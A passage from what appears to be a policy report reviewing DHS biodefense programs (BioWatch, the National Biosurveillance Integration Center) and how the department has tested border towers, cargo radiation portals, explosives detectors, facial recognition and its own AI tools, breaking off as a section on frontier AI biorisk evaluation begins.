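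A lack of money does not explain BD21's failure well, at least up to the pause. McDonnell had enough money set aside for all 12 early sites. Rasicot attributed the pause to uncertainty about the technology, and the senators who questioned him wanted the project to go faster. BioWatch had cost $1.6 billion by early 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times.

The CWMD Office's uncertain future probably did more damage later. Between October 2023 and February 2024, around the time its legal authority expired, the office lost 24 federal employees, about a tenth of its staff. Callahan put the loss at more than 300 person-years of experience. These departures cannot explain a pause that began in June 2022, but they may help explain why BD21 did not recover.

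Experts disagree about whether a better detector was available. Asha George, the Biodefense Commission's executive director, told senators in February 2022 that her top recommendation was to shut down and replace both BioWatch and BD21. She said the commission had looked at other technologies and that "these technologies exist," HSToday reported. HSToday's *DHS BioWatch Can and Should Be Replaced Within Months, Report Urges* describes the commission's view that BD21 had failed to obtain them. But Stephen Morse, a microbiologist who spent 32 years at CDC, said in 2019 that the technology had not evolved enough to replace BioWatch effectively.

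They may have had different devices in mind, since Morse was talking about triggers. More fundamentally, the dispute is hard to settle because DHS had not set clear requirements for a replacement, as the commission itself pointed out. Without them, DHS can't say whether a company's detector is good enough to buy. The commission urged Congress to make DHS redefine BioWatch's mission and write new requirements, which would be useful even if the commission is wrong to be optimistic about the technology.

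### The case for the relationships

Some supporters of BioWatch value it mainly for the people it brings together. A city with samplers has to get its health department, laboratory, police and emergency managers to agree on what they would do about an alarm, and those contacts could help in any outbreak. Even critics accept part of this argument. At the February 2022 hearing published as the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Addressing the Gaps in America's Biosecurity Preparedness* (2023), Senator Gary Peters said in his opening statement that BioWatch and BD21 had not measurably improved the country's ability to identify biological threats, but that they had improved coordination between the federal government and its local partners.

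According to Callahan, BioWatch staff gave more than 300 trainings a year to nearly 1,700 people and helped with over 100 exercises and drills, or about three for each metropolitan area. These counts of activity do not show that anyone responded better to an emergency as a result.

There is also evidence against the claim. In March 2021 the DHS Office of Inspector General found that problems with information sharing, which the program's supporters praise, reduced the nation's readiness for a biological attack. Rasicot acknowledged in 2022 that local coordinators had not been hearing from headquarters about the program's direction, and that state and local agencies were paying much of the cost of exercises. But the local partners GAO interviewed that year were satisfied with the CWMD Office's support, though they wanted more communication.

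The relationships probably exist and have some value, but they are a weak argument for the samplers because DHS could pay for joint training and exercises without collecting 600 filters a day. The best counterargument is that a daily task and an occasional alarm keep busy officials involved in a way that a voluntary workshop would not. This is plausible, and DHS could test it by comparing BioWatch cities with similar cities that have no samplers. Only one of the nine measures in the 2026 notice, attendance at the advisory committee, directly concerns these relationships.

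## The National Biosurveillance Integration Center and its search for a useful role

Unlike BioWatch, which collects its own evidence, NBIC depends on others for nearly all of its data. Congress created the center in the Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act of 2007, with a remit covering human, animal and plant health, food, and the environment. By 2023 NBIC had a sizeable readership, but the service it provided was quite different from the one described in the law.

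### What the law required

The idea behind integration is that an outbreak may first appear as small anomalies in several agencies' data. Suppose that wildlife officials find more dead birds than usual, veterans' hospitals see more patients with fever, and inspectors notice sick poultry. Suppose each signal is four times as likely during an outbreak as in a normal week, the signals are otherwise unrelated, and an outbreak has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting in any given week (invented figures). An agency that sees only its own signal should put the chance of an outbreak at about 0.4% and will probably do nothing, while an analyst who sees all three should put it at about 6%, enough to start making phone calls.

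The law required NBIC to consolidate data from all relevant surveillance systems at its member agencies. It was to analyze the data with the best available statistical tools, as close to real time as practical, and alert federal, state, local and tribal agencies to anything that could become a national emergency. Member agencies were to connect their data systems to NBIC's, lend it staff and use their "best efforts" to share information.

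However, GAO pointed out in 2009 that participation was voluntary, because a member was any agency that had signed a memorandum of understanding and no agency had to sign one.

DHS had been trying to do this since 2004, when it began coordinating a group of agencies called the National Biosurveillance Integration System. NBIC took over the group in 2007. Around the same time, a presidential directive required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to build a national surveillance system for human health, with no role for DHS. NBIC's mandate therefore overlapped from the start with that of HHS, which had far more medical data and expertise.

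### From news reports to a daily email

GAO's 2015 audit of NBIC sorted the center's duties into three roles. As an analyzer, NBIC is supposed to combine datasets to find what can't be seen in any one of them. As a coordinator, it brings agencies together to interpret an event, and as an innovator, it develops new tools for all of them.

In 2015, a DHS watch desk scanned public sources around the clock. Each day, NBIC's analysts read its findings, along with reports from partner agencies, and met in the late morning to decide what was significant. In the afternoon they circulated an internal review of what they knew, when they had learned it and from what source. Later they emailed partners the Monitoring List, a set of short summaries of current outbreaks. NBIC also wrote longer reports on major outbreaks, and special reports before events such as the Super Bowl and the Little League World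 Series.

Software does much of the scanning. In 2009 NBIC used a keyword search of the internet and a service that filtered more than 13,000 overseas media sources in over 34 languages. By 2023 its Biofeeds software collected and sorted about 15,000 articles a day, according to Currie, who directed the third audit. This is a sensible way to look for outbreaks abroad, because a local newspaper may mention a strange illness before any government confirms it.

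NBIC's analysts also hold a daily teleconference at which other agencies' experts can add context. GAO gave the example of local news stories that suggest food contamination. A food safety agency might recall similar trouble in the same region, and the agencies might then agree to investigate and report their findings on the next day's call.

This process works without any of the agency data that the law required NBIC to consolidate. In 2009, more than 98% of the data NBIC used came from public sources outside the federal government.

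### What the partners held back

NBIC most wanted raw data from the first days of an outbreak, such as the codes that emergency rooms enter for patients' symptoms before a laboratory diagnosis. GAO found that, as of October 2009, it was receiving no raw data from its partners. Five agencies sent finished reports, but their leaders had to approve these first, and the reports usually concerned outbreaks already detected. Seven of the 11 partner agencies had signed a memorandum of understanding. Only one had completed the further agreement needed to transfer data electronically. That agreement covered a single source of food safety data, and the agency had not sent any yet.

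Only two partner agencies had lent staff to NBIC, and one of them had let the arrangement lapse, partly because of its budget and partly because it had not found the assignment very valuable. Officials from seven of the 14 agency components that GAO interviewed said NBIC's requests did not match the staff they had. One component had only one person senior enough to qualify and needed that person for its own work.

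This stemmed from doubt about what NBIC was for. Officials from 12 of the 14 components were either unsure of the value of taking part or confused about the center's purpose. One group said NBIC had been unable to show that it had anything unique to add during the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. After a tabletop exercise, some participants thought that in a real emergency agencies would bypass NBIC and go to DHS's National Operations Center. Officials from five components were wary of sharing data because they feared NBIC would misread it or pass it on without checking.

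NBIC was responsible for some of this confusion. Officials from eight components said it had not followed up properly when they asked how it would use their data or staff. NBIC had drafted a strategic plan that included a mission statement, but it did not intend to share the plan with its partners because it considered it an internal document. GAO recommended that NBIC work with its partners on a strategy for overcoming these barriers, and NBIC issued one in 2012.

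### What the partners got in return

The new strategy did not win NBIC the support of the agencies it most needed. In 2015 GAO reported on 19 federal agencies, 11 of which had major biosurveillance duties. Eight of those 11 said NBIC's products did little or nothing to help them identify outbreaks, generally because the agencies produced the information themselves or could get it faster from another agency. Ten of the 11 were already combining information from outside their own fields.

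The eight agencies with smaller roles were more positive. Five said that NBIC helped them identify outbreaks to a moderate extent, and some explained that they lacked the time or staff to read everything. But partners in both groups said that NBIC's products rarely contained new analysis. Officials from one of the main agencies complained that NBIC did not "connect the dots" between different kinds of information.

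Only five of the 19 agencies shared raw data, three provided a dedicated liaison, and two regularly joined the daily call. Some reasons for withholding data were legal. The Food and Drug Administration could not pass on companies' confidential information, and privacy law limited what the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could share. Others were matters of trust. One agency worried that wide circulation of its data could disrupt agricultural trade, and another feared that DHS, which has a law enforcement role, might share health data with people who would not understand them. In some cases, agencies had no timely data to share. Water utilities, for example, reported violations of drinking water standards to the Environmental Protection Agency only once a quarter.

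A budget of $10 million to $13 million a year from fiscal 2012 through 2015 limited NBIC's work on new tools. NBIC asked its partners to suggest projects, received 13 proposals and funded the one the partners had ranked third, because the top two were not ready to start. The project produced a standard method for analysts to communicate uncertainty, which the BioWatch program, then in the same DHS office, could also have used.

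### Why more authority might not have been enough

Agencies wanted evidence that NBIC was useful before they gave it data, but NBIC needed the data to become useful and had no power to demand it. DHS could face a similar problem with AI companies that control access to their models.

The agencies with the best data also employed the people who understood it best. To tell CDC something new about human disease, NBIC would have had to analyze CDC's data better than CDC did or combine it with data from another field. NBIC could do neither without the data, and it mostly summarized public information. Officials from two agencies told GAO that the information NBIC sent them about their fields generally came from reports their own agencies had published.

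Congress could have overcome some of the agencies' reluctance by giving NBIC the power to compel them to share data, but much of CDC's data comes from state and local governments under agreements that forbid CDC to pass it on. CDC officials told Currie that renegotiating these agreements one by one would be impractical. CDC can share some data after removing anything that identifies patients, but by then the data may be too old to act on.

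HHS's experience also suggests that a legal mandate is not enough to get health data integrated. Since 2006, Congress has required the department to create a nationwide, near-real-time network for human health data. In 2022, auditors found that HHS had made minimal progress and had not defined the standards that systems would need to exchange data. If the department that includes CDC could not integrate human health data, a small DHS office was unlikely to integrate those data with data from other agencies.

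There was also no good evidence that integration would provide early warning, even if NBIC had all the data. Seven of the 19 agencies volunteered doubts about this to GAO. Officials from one noted that no peer-reviewed study had confirmed the idea and that nobody had ever detected a large biological threat this way. An NBIC official also doubted it because most detection methods compare current conditions with a known baseline, and analysts may not be watching the right baseline when something unexpected begins. The 6% in the invented example above has the same weakness, since to calculate it an analyst must know how often dead birds, fevers and sick poultry turn up in normal weeks.

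### Five options for NBIC

In 2015, GAO set out five options for Congress and DHS but made no recommendations and did not estimate the options' costs.

| Option | What it would involve | Possible benefit | Costs and drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen analysis | New legal powers and money to obtain data and statistical tools | Findings that no single agency could produce, perhaps in time for an earlier warning | Probably more than NBIC's whole budget; possible changes to privacy law; useful data may not exist |
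| Strengthen coordination | Authority to oversee the national biosurveillance strategy and help coordinate agencies in a crisis | Clear leadership and fuller participation | Conflict with White House staff who already do some of this; other departments might not accept direction from a small DHS office |
| Expand innovation | Leadership of research on new tools for all the partners | Better shared tools and less duplicated research | Probably more than NBIC's whole budget; new expertise and a major restructuring |
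| Continue the 2012 plan | No change in powers | Time for relationships to mature; smaller agencies keep reports they like | Missing data and partners' doubts would probably persist |
| Repeal the statute | An end to integration through NBIC, with the possibility of giving the job to another agency | Savings on a center with limited effect | Loss of what NBIC had built; another agency might meet the same resistance |

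Only the first option directly addressed the missing data, but it would have required a large commitment to an unproven idea. DHS could have tested the idea cheaply by asking a few agencies for old data with patients' identities removed and checking whether a combined analysis would have found known outbreaks sooner. The test would have either given NBIC evidence to show reluctant partners or made the case for repeal much stronger.

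Thirteen of the 19 agencies considered it very or moderately important to have a federal integrator. This made the case against repeal look stronger than it was, because an agency could want an integrator without wanting NBIC to do the job. A better argument was that 12 or 13 agencies (GAO gives both figures) said NBIC had improved. Congress left the statute in place, and DHS in effect chose to continue with NBIC.

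### The 2023 audit

In November 2023, Currie reported that NBIC had made progress in getting data. Since June 2017, VA has let authorized NBIC analysts use aggregated data from its medical records that does not identify patients. NBIC helped the Interior Department upgrade a database of wildlife deaths and illnesses, and can now extract data from it. It also gained access to customs data on flights and cargo, and bought access to ambulance and other emergency medical records. Some of this is close to the early data that NBIC lacked in 2009.

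NBIC made slower progress on staffing. It had liaisons from the same three departments as in 2015 (Interior, Veterans Affairs and Agriculture), though it had identified funding for three more. As of April 2023, it had six federal employees and about 30 contractors.

NBIC was building a platform called the Biosurveillance Ecosystem to store its data and let analysts examine different kinds together, such as wildlife records and news articles. By June 2023, sixteen years after the law, only its communication features worked. Officials blamed the pandemic, reorganizations within DHS and an inadequate contract, and said a new contract would provide more resources.

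Officials from 11 of the 12 federal agencies interviewed, all but CDC, said their staff routinely looked at NBIC's products, which they considered accurate and reliable. But officials from four agencies, including CDC and the Defense Department's medical intelligence center, said they generally did not rely on NBIC as a key source.

These results do not prove that opinion had improved since 2015, because Currie chose the 12 agencies partly for their familiarity with NBIC and asked different questions. In both years, the agencies that knew least about disease tended to find the center most useful. NBIC's officials said most of their federal readers worked outside public health, in fields like emergency management and law enforcement. NBIC had found a role summarizing outbreaks for people who need to know about them but don't have time to follow them. This service is useful, but those readers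 don't hold the data needed for early warning.

NBIC's own survey in March 2023 gave more favorable results. Of the respondents, 84% said their organizations used its information, 72% said it included things they did not see elsewhere, and 52% said they had first learned of an emerging event from an NBIC product. But only 148 of 1,522 recipients replied, 53% of them from DHS itself and just 10 from HHS. People who ignore a daily email are also unlikely to answer a survey about it. From 2019 through 2022, recipients opened between 16% and 21% of NBIC's emails on average, although many could read the main points in a preview.

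Currie's main criticism was that NBIC could not properly assess its own results. In its 2019 strategic plan, NBIC promised a "percent improvement" in how well it met the needs of other DHS offices, but it set no target, and the 2023 survey had no question that could measure the change. A supporting plan that was due every year first came out in March 2023, six months before the end of the period it covered. One of its milestones was to strengthen relationships within DHS, but none of the actions it listed would have done so. DHS agreed to put clear measures and deadlines in future plans, as NBIC had already done in a separate plan for working with state and local governments.

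The most important measure is how much warning NBIC gives, and better milestones would still leave it out. NBIC could calculate this from its own files if it still keeps a daily record of what it knew and when. For each major outbreak, it could compare the date of its first report with the dates of the first public report and the first alert from another agency. Currie describes no such comparison, and BioWatch's published measures have a similar gap.

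### COVID-19 and avian influenza

NBIC began tracking the new coronavirus in early January 2020 and says it produced more than 2,000 reports and other products about the disease, including 71 detailed reports averaging about 40 pages each. Its list of recipients grew from roughly 1,300 to 1,950 in the first year of the pandemic.

Officials from four of the 12 agencies told Currie that this information had supported their understanding or decisions. VA and the U.S. Geological Survey found the summaries helpful early on, while CDC was still preparing public guidance. An Agriculture Department official said NBIC remained their primary source for what they shared with colleagues, including the agency's leaders.

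NBIC also did some original analysis. It worked with HHS to adapt a US model to estimate how many hospital beds and ventilators Mexico and Canada would need, because DHS wanted to know whether patients might cross the border for treatment. With CDC, it used data on international flights to estimate how the disease might spread. This was roughly the kind of integration Congress had in mind, since analysts can combine customs and disease data to answer a question they couldn't answer with either alone. NBIC says the flight analysis was meant to inform decisions on travel restrictions and airport screening, but no public evidence shows whether it changed any.

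The outbreak in Wuhan was public by the end of December 2019, so NBIC was reporting quickly on something already in the news, not detecting it early. Almost all the evidence comes from NBIC's own account or from the recollections of people who liked its reports.

Avian influenza is a better test of the center's purpose because it involves several agencies. The virus affects wild birds, poultry and the food supply, and it can infect people. An outbreak that began in December 2014 affected more than 48 million birds in the United States. During that outbreak, NBIC combined information from CDC and two Agriculture Department agencies into a report that covered the effects on the food chain and whether the virus could spread to people. An agency with a supporting role in biosurveillance praised the report to GAO.

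When the virus returned in January 2022, the Agriculture Department detected it, and NBIC then monitored the outbreak using animal health agencies' websites. The audits give no example of NBIC detecting avian influenza before the responsible agency did, or predicting where it would spread. Auditors read 31 Monitoring Lists sent to Congress between September 2022 and March 2023. Of the 14 outbreaks these covered, avian influenza was the only one that primarily affected animals. The sample is small, but it suggests that the daily email was mostly about human disease, which NBIC's readers had the most other ways to follow.

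### NBIC in 2026

When Congress broke up the CWMD Office, it separated NBIC from BioWatch. NBIC went to the Office of the Secretary and Executive Management, part of DHS headquarters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's statement on the spending bill lists $24.036 million for the center in fiscal 2026. That is about 50% more than the roughly $16 million it received in each of fiscal 2022 and 2023, although the figures may not cover exactly the same costs. DHS does not appear to have published a count of NBIC's staff since April 2023.

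The center may not stay at headquarters for long. The administration's fiscal 2027 budget request proposed moving it to a new office within the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of DHS that helps protect computer networks and physical infrastructure. This would be NBIC's fourth home since 2007. When NBIC moved into the CWMD Office, DHS reassigned both federal employees on its outreach team. NBIC then stopped surveying its users, and its advisory board did not meet again until 2021. Losing touch with other agencies for several years was a serious setback because NBIC gets its data by persuading them to share it.

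## How DHS has assessed other technologies

BioWatch and NBIC attracted auditors because they were struggling, so they may not be typical of DHS. GAO grouped Gen-3 with a chain of sensor towers on the Mexican border and a machine for finding nuclear material in cargo, two other DHS purchases that ran into testing trouble in the rush to deploy them. DHS canceled both. A fair comparison should also include technologies that DHS has tested more successfully, such as airport explosives detectors and facial recognition.

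### The border towers

The Secure Border Initiative Network (SBInet) was a "virtual fence" of towers with radar and cameras that let Border Patrol agents in a command center watch for people crossing the border. In September 2006, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), a part of DHS, hired Boeing to build it. When DHS canceled further purchases in January 2011, it had spent nearly $1 billion and covered 53 miles of the Arizona border, according to GAO's *Arizona Border Surveillance Technology* (2011).

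Boeing ran most of the early tests while CBP staff watched. GAO's *Secure Border Initiative* (January 2010) found that testers had rewritten more than 70% of the procedures for key tests while carrying them out. Correcting a faulty procedure can be reasonable, but these changes bypassed the documented quality checks. CBP's program office complained to Boeing that some of the changes appeared "designed to pass the test instead of being designed to qualify the system."

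CBP's staff therefore recognized the problem, and they had hired another contractor to check Boeing's test documents. But they had no detailed criteria for judging the documents and too little time to read them. They let one test go ahead without reviewing its plan. From March 2008 to July 2009, testers found about 1,300 defects, and they generally found new ones faster than existing ones were fixed.

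CBP also lowered the standard SBInet had to meet. In a second audit, *Secure Border Initiative* (May 2010), GAO reported that the system could now pass while identifying fewer than half of the "items of interest" that crossed the border. DHS later loosened Gen-3's sensitivity target too, but it commissioned a study of how the change would affect public health. For SBInet, DHS had not identified the expected benefits, so it could not judge how much benefit would be lost with a weaker system.

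The most useful test was the last one, in October and November 2010, when the Army Test and Evaluation Command examined SBInet near Tucson with Border Patrol agents operating it. The radar registered an average of 26,000 hits a day, thousands of them false. The Army judged the system "effective with limitations" but "not operationally suitable," because it was unreliable. It also concluded that the towers made only a slight difference to agents' success in intercepting people.

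The agents liked SBInet and said in questionnaires that it made them safer and better informed. They may well have been right, since a tower can do both without leading to more arrests. CBP replied to the Army that operators had learned to deal with the false detections and that many of the failures were routine reboots.

It is unclear how much the Army's work influenced the cancellation. GAO's *Border Security* records DHS's account that the Secretary, Janet Napolitano, relied on the Army's tests, an independent study of the alternatives and the Border Patrol's own assessment. But Napolitano said in her announcement that it was too early to quantify the technology's effectiveness, and the Army did not issue its final report until March 2011. CBP had already decided to keep using the existing towers and had no plan to deal with the faults the Army found.

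By then, GAO had published 26 reports and testimonies on the program's weaknesses. Napolitano ordered a reassessment in January 2010 and froze most new spending that March, 11 days after DHS received a draft of GAO's second audit. As with Gen-3, DHS already had doubts, but outside pressure probably hastened the decision.

### The nuclear cargo portals

American ports screen trucks and containers with monitors that detect radiation but cannot identify its source, so harmless cargo such as ceramic tiles can set them off. The advanced spectroscopic portal was supposed to distinguish dangerous material from harmless cargo. The Domestic Nuclear Detection Office, then the part of DHS responsible for such equipment, planned to deploy the portals, which would have cost about $2 billion.

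The office tested the portals in Nevada in February and March 2007. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2007) called the methods biased because the office had made practice runs with almost all the materials and combinations it would use in the formal tests, and had let the contractors adjust their machines to recognize them. An AI developer makes the same mistake by testing a model on questions that were in its training data, since the score is then weak evidence of how the model will handle anything new.

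In a later round of tests, the office made too few runs to support its conclusions. GAO calculated that in one case the portal's true rate of identifying a radioactive source could have been anywhere from about 15% to 85%. Four correct identifications in eight runs would give roughly that range at 95% confidence, and estimating the rate to within 10 percentage points would take about 100 runs. The office had designed this round to find faults in the software, and a few runs can be enough for that, but it also used the results to compare machines.

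Congress had required the Secretary of Homeland Security to certify that the portals offered a significant improvement before DHS bought them in quantity. The Secretary eventually recognized the weaknesses of this round of testing and, according to GAO, did not use its results in the certification decision.

DHS then improved its testing of the portals, and the preliminary results showed the technology's limits, according to the full title of GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2009). EHS Today's *New Report Finds Fault with Radiation Portal Monitors, Better Technology Needed* quotes Senator Joseph Lieberman, who was pleased that DHS's Science and Technology Directorate had helped make the tests more reliable but disappointed that the portals were only slightly better than the existing monitors.

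After the portals failed field validation tests in 2009, DHS gave up on using them to screen all cargo and kept them only for second inspections. Defense Daily put the cost of the reduced program at about $350 million for 200 to 300 machines. The portals failed again in 2010, according to GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2013), and DHS canceled the program. It also accepted GAO's recommendation to require reviews of the lessons from canceled programs.

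Within about three years, DHS went from a test that favored its own product to tests that helped end the project. Congress and GAO had pressed it heavily, but the change shows that a DHS office can correct poor methods fairly quickly. One technical weakness lasted longer. The National Research Council's *Evaluating Testing, Costs, and Benefits of Advanced Spectroscopic Portals* (2011) noted that the companies had apparently not delivered the modular design DHS had specified, which would have let DHS combine the best hardware with the best software for interpreting the data. The council advised DHS to consult experts beyond the very small group it had used until then.

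### The Bioterrorism Risk Assessment

In the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, DHS evaluated a threat rather than a machine. The assessment estimated the probability of each step in an attack, from choosing a pathogen to releasing it, and combined these with casualty estimates. DHS used the results to rank pathogens. Because the assessment was a model rather than a purchase, most of the harm from a mistake would come from the decisions it guided, including decisions about BioWatch.

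The National Academies' main objection in 2008 was that the model treated terrorists' choices as if they were random events with fixed probabilities. Terrorists can adapt to defenses. Suppose that attackers have an 80% chance of choosing pathogen A and a 20% chance of choosing B, and that either would cause 10,000 casualties. A new drug cuts the casualties from A to 1,000. With fixed probabilities, the expected toll falls from 10,000 to 2,800. But attackers who know about the drug will choose B, and the toll stays at 10,000. (All these figures are invented.)

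The National Academies advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected such faults, but DHS kept using it without making all the recommended changes. Too few biological attacks have occurred to check the estimated probabilities against experience, so criticism from outside experts was about the only test available.

DHS also had trouble keeping this kind of work current. A 2007 presidential directive called for a combined assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks at least every two years. The Los Angeles Times article *Trump administration has gutted programs aimed at detecting weapons of mass destruction* reported that DHS had stopped work on the latest update, which was then more than two years overdue.

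### Explosives detectors and facial recognition

The strongest candidate for a success is the Transportation Security Laboratory near Atlantic City, New Jersey, part of the Science and Technology Directorate. It tests the machines that scan checked bags for bombs. Technicians hide real explosives in luggage and measure how often a machine finds them and how often it raises a false alarm. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening, uses the results to decide which machines it can buy.

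This process is based on a law that Congress passed in 1990, after the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie. The law required proof that detection equipment could find the amounts and types of explosive likely to destroy an airliner. The tests had to represent realistic conditions, and outside scientists had to help design them. Congress therefore based the standard on the harm that the equipment was supposed to prevent, and BioWatch had no standard of this kind.

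DHS deserves only part of the credit, because it inherited the laboratory and much of its method from the Federal Aviation Administration. The detailed standards are secret, for good reason, so the public cannot judge how demanding they are.

Certification also covers only the machine. In 2015, undercover testers from the DHS inspector general's office reportedly got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The tests covered passenger screening, not the certified baggage scanners, so they don't contradict the scanners' certification. But they measured the whole checkpoint, including the staff, and DHS has never been able to test a BioWatch network this way.

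The directorate's tests of facial recognition are easier to examine. In its Biometric Technology Rallies, companies bring cameras and matching software to a test site in Maryland, and volunteers walk through as they might at an airport. In 2020, with 582 volunteers, the median system identified about 93% of people without masks and 77% of people with them. The best system identified about 96% of people with masks. These results are useful because an airport official can learn from them how much masks matter and how widely products differ.

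Companies and DHS agencies can use the rallies to compare products, but no large purchase depends on passing one, which makes them a fairly easy assignment for an institution. The testers took real measurements and published an unflattering median, but nobody had to cancel a favored program as a result.

### How DHS checks its own AI

DHS must also assess the AI it uses. Federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI, and the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires safeguards for "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before deployment, an impact assessment and continued monitoring.

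At the end of 2024, DHS seemed to be managing its uses of AI well. DHS (2024) reported 29 deployed uses that affected safety or rights, of which 24 met the minimum practices then in force and five had short extensions. That year's inventory listed 158 active uses, up from 67 in 2023, and Just Security considered it a significant achievement.

The DHS inspector general praised steps such as the appointment of a chief AI officer but listed 20 areas for improvement, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts* reports that DHS had no standard process for verifying that its AI complied with federal rules, and that it reported 13 AI uses at least a year late. The inspector general also found 66 uses that DHS had left out of its public reporting, according to Nextgov's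 *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined a single tool in more depth. DHS had listed two uses of AI for cybersecurity, but officials told GAO that one of them was not AI. GAO examined the other, a tool that finds personal information so that DHS does not share it unnecessarily. Of the 11 practices GAO selected for managing AI, DHS had fully carried out four and partly carried out five. The two it had not carried out at all were documenting where the tool's data came from and assessing whether the data were reliable. DHS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, but GAO still listed all eight as open two years later. GAO keeps a recommendation open until it has confirmed a fix, so DHS may have made more progress than the list suggests.

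Mobile Fortify, an app that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to identify people from their faces and fingerprints, is a more serious case. ICE began using it on May 20, 2025. FedScoop reported that eight months later, ICE was still working on the impact assessment and had not finished developing ways to monitor for harm. In its June 2026 entry for the app, DHS says that monitoring is now sufficient but gives no accuracy rate, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). In the same entry, ICE says that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the app's models, which belong to matching systems that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) operates. CBP may have tested them thoroughly, but ICE still needs to know how they perform on photos that its officers take in the street.

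DHS can also avoid the safeguards by deciding that a use is not high-impact. Of 238 uses in one 2026 inventory, it classed 55 as high-impact and decided that another 49, though presumed high-impact, were not, according to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*. The second group includes ELITE, a tool that extracts addresses from records to help ICE find people. DHS's reason is that officers review the leads before acting. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude 2026), by an analyst at Democracy Forward, a legal group that opposes the administration's policies, calls this defense a fallacy. Human review is a safeguard only if the reviewers catch the errors. DHS could check this by recording how often officers reject an address and how often the addresses they accept are wrong.

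DHS revised the inventory in July 2026, more than three months after OMB's deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that DHS had filled in most of the missing safeguards, reclassified a TSA screening tool as high-impact, and described a translation tool well. But CBP downgraded an identity app for travelers without explanation and deleted its previously listed safeguards. DHS did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment before publication.

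In February, GAO found that DHS's AI inventory contained the required information. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that DHS and ICE had not met even the current administration's minimal standards of transparency. The two findings can be reconciled, because a complete inventory entry may still not show whether the tool works. DHS does not appear to have answered the October analysis directly.

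On the day that analysis appeared, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson 2026) quoted an ICE spokesperson as saying that the agency's AI is subject to governance and reporting requirements. But DHS's new AI directive, in effect since September, lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its prohibitions, if the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. Some power to grant exceptions is normal, but according to Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, these waivers need no independent review or public notice and never expire.

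This is good evidence that DHS documents its AI unevenly, but weaker evidence that it tests AI badly, since it may have unpublished results. However, DHS deployed Mobile Fortify before it had finished assessing it, as it did with BioWatch.

### Comparing the cases

The table compares the cases on whether DHS had a standard in advance, how realistic the tests were, who ran them, and whether DHS learned from experience in the field.

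| Case | Standard set in advance | Realistic testing | Independent testers | Feedback from use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioWatch Gen-2 | No | Partly | Yes | Slow; false alarms led to better tests |
| BioWatch Gen-3 | Yes, but poorly justified | Partly | Yes | Field trial informed the cancellation |
| SBInet, early tests | Yes, but later relaxed | Partly | No | Agents' early concerns recorded |
| SBInet, Army test | Yes, but already relaxed | Yes | Yes | CBP had no plan to act on the faults |
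| Cargo portals, 2007 | Unclear | No | No | None yet |
| Cargo portals, later tests | Yes, through Congress | Yes, including field trials | Partly | Failed trials led to cancellation |
| Bioterrorism Risk Assessment | No | Not possible | Outside review afterward | Almost none possible |
| Explosives detectors | Yes, by law | Largely | Separate from the buyer, but within DHS | Undercover tests of checkpoints |
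| Facial recognition rallies | Yes | Staged, with real people | Separate from the companies | Limited |
| DHS's own AI | Required safeguards, but seldom a published accuracy target | Seldom public | Seldom evident | Required, but results seldom public |

DHS's success in assessing technologies is only loosely related to which office did the work. The Domestic Nuclear Detection Office was responsible for both the biased portal tests and the better ones that followed. The Science and Technology Directorate was involved in most of the sound work, but it also ran BioWatch until 2007 without setting performance requirements. The directorate may do better when it is testing someone else's product.

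How hard a technology is to test matters more. A tester can put a real explosive in a suitcase or a real face in front of a camera, but cannot release anthrax in Chicago or observe a thousand terrorist plots. However, this difficulty only partly excuses poor testing. SBInet was comparatively easy to test, because a tester could walk across the desert in front of its radar, yet its early tests were poor. DHS could also have written down what BioWatch had to achieve, even though the system was hard to test.

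Independent testers clearly help. The Army gave a much franker account of SBInet than Boeing did from its own tests, although some of the difference arose because the Army examined a finished system in the field. But DHS could not say whether Gen-2 was good enough even after capable outside laboratories had tested it, because DHS had set no requirements.

A better explanation may be that DHS assesses technology well when a bad result can still prevent a purchase. Congress required proof that explosives detectors and cargo portals worked before they could be bought, and DHS's acquisition board had not yet approved Gen-3 for production. Gen-2, the 53 miles of border towers and Mobile Fortify were already in use when the important results were due. This explanation is drawn from these same cases, so it would need testing on other programs.

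These programs are too few to show how much a capable office, a testable task and independent testers each affect whether an assessment succeeds. Those three yes-or-no factors can combine in eight ways, and a fair comparison would need several programs of each kind. Some of the best evidence, on explosives detectors, is also secret. But one example is enough to show that DHS can run a sound test, and the later work on the portals provides it. Gen-2 likewise shows that hiring independent testers does not guarantee a useful answer.

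## Who tests frontier AI models for biological risk, and what DHS does

DHS has no known program to test whether frontier AI models could help someone build a biological weapon. The companies that make the models do most of this testing, along with a small center in the Commerce Department, the national laboratories and private evaluators. DHS does have a formal role in assessing frontier models, but the June 2026 executive order that assigned it concerns hacking and does not mention biology.

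### How an evaluation works

Assessors start an evaluation by defining the threat. "AI could help terrorists" is too vague to test, much as "detect a catastrophic attack" was for BioWatch. A usable definition specifies who the attacker is, what skills they already have and what they are trying to make. A model might help a beginner trying to produce a known pathogen far more than an expert team trying to design a new one, or the reverse.

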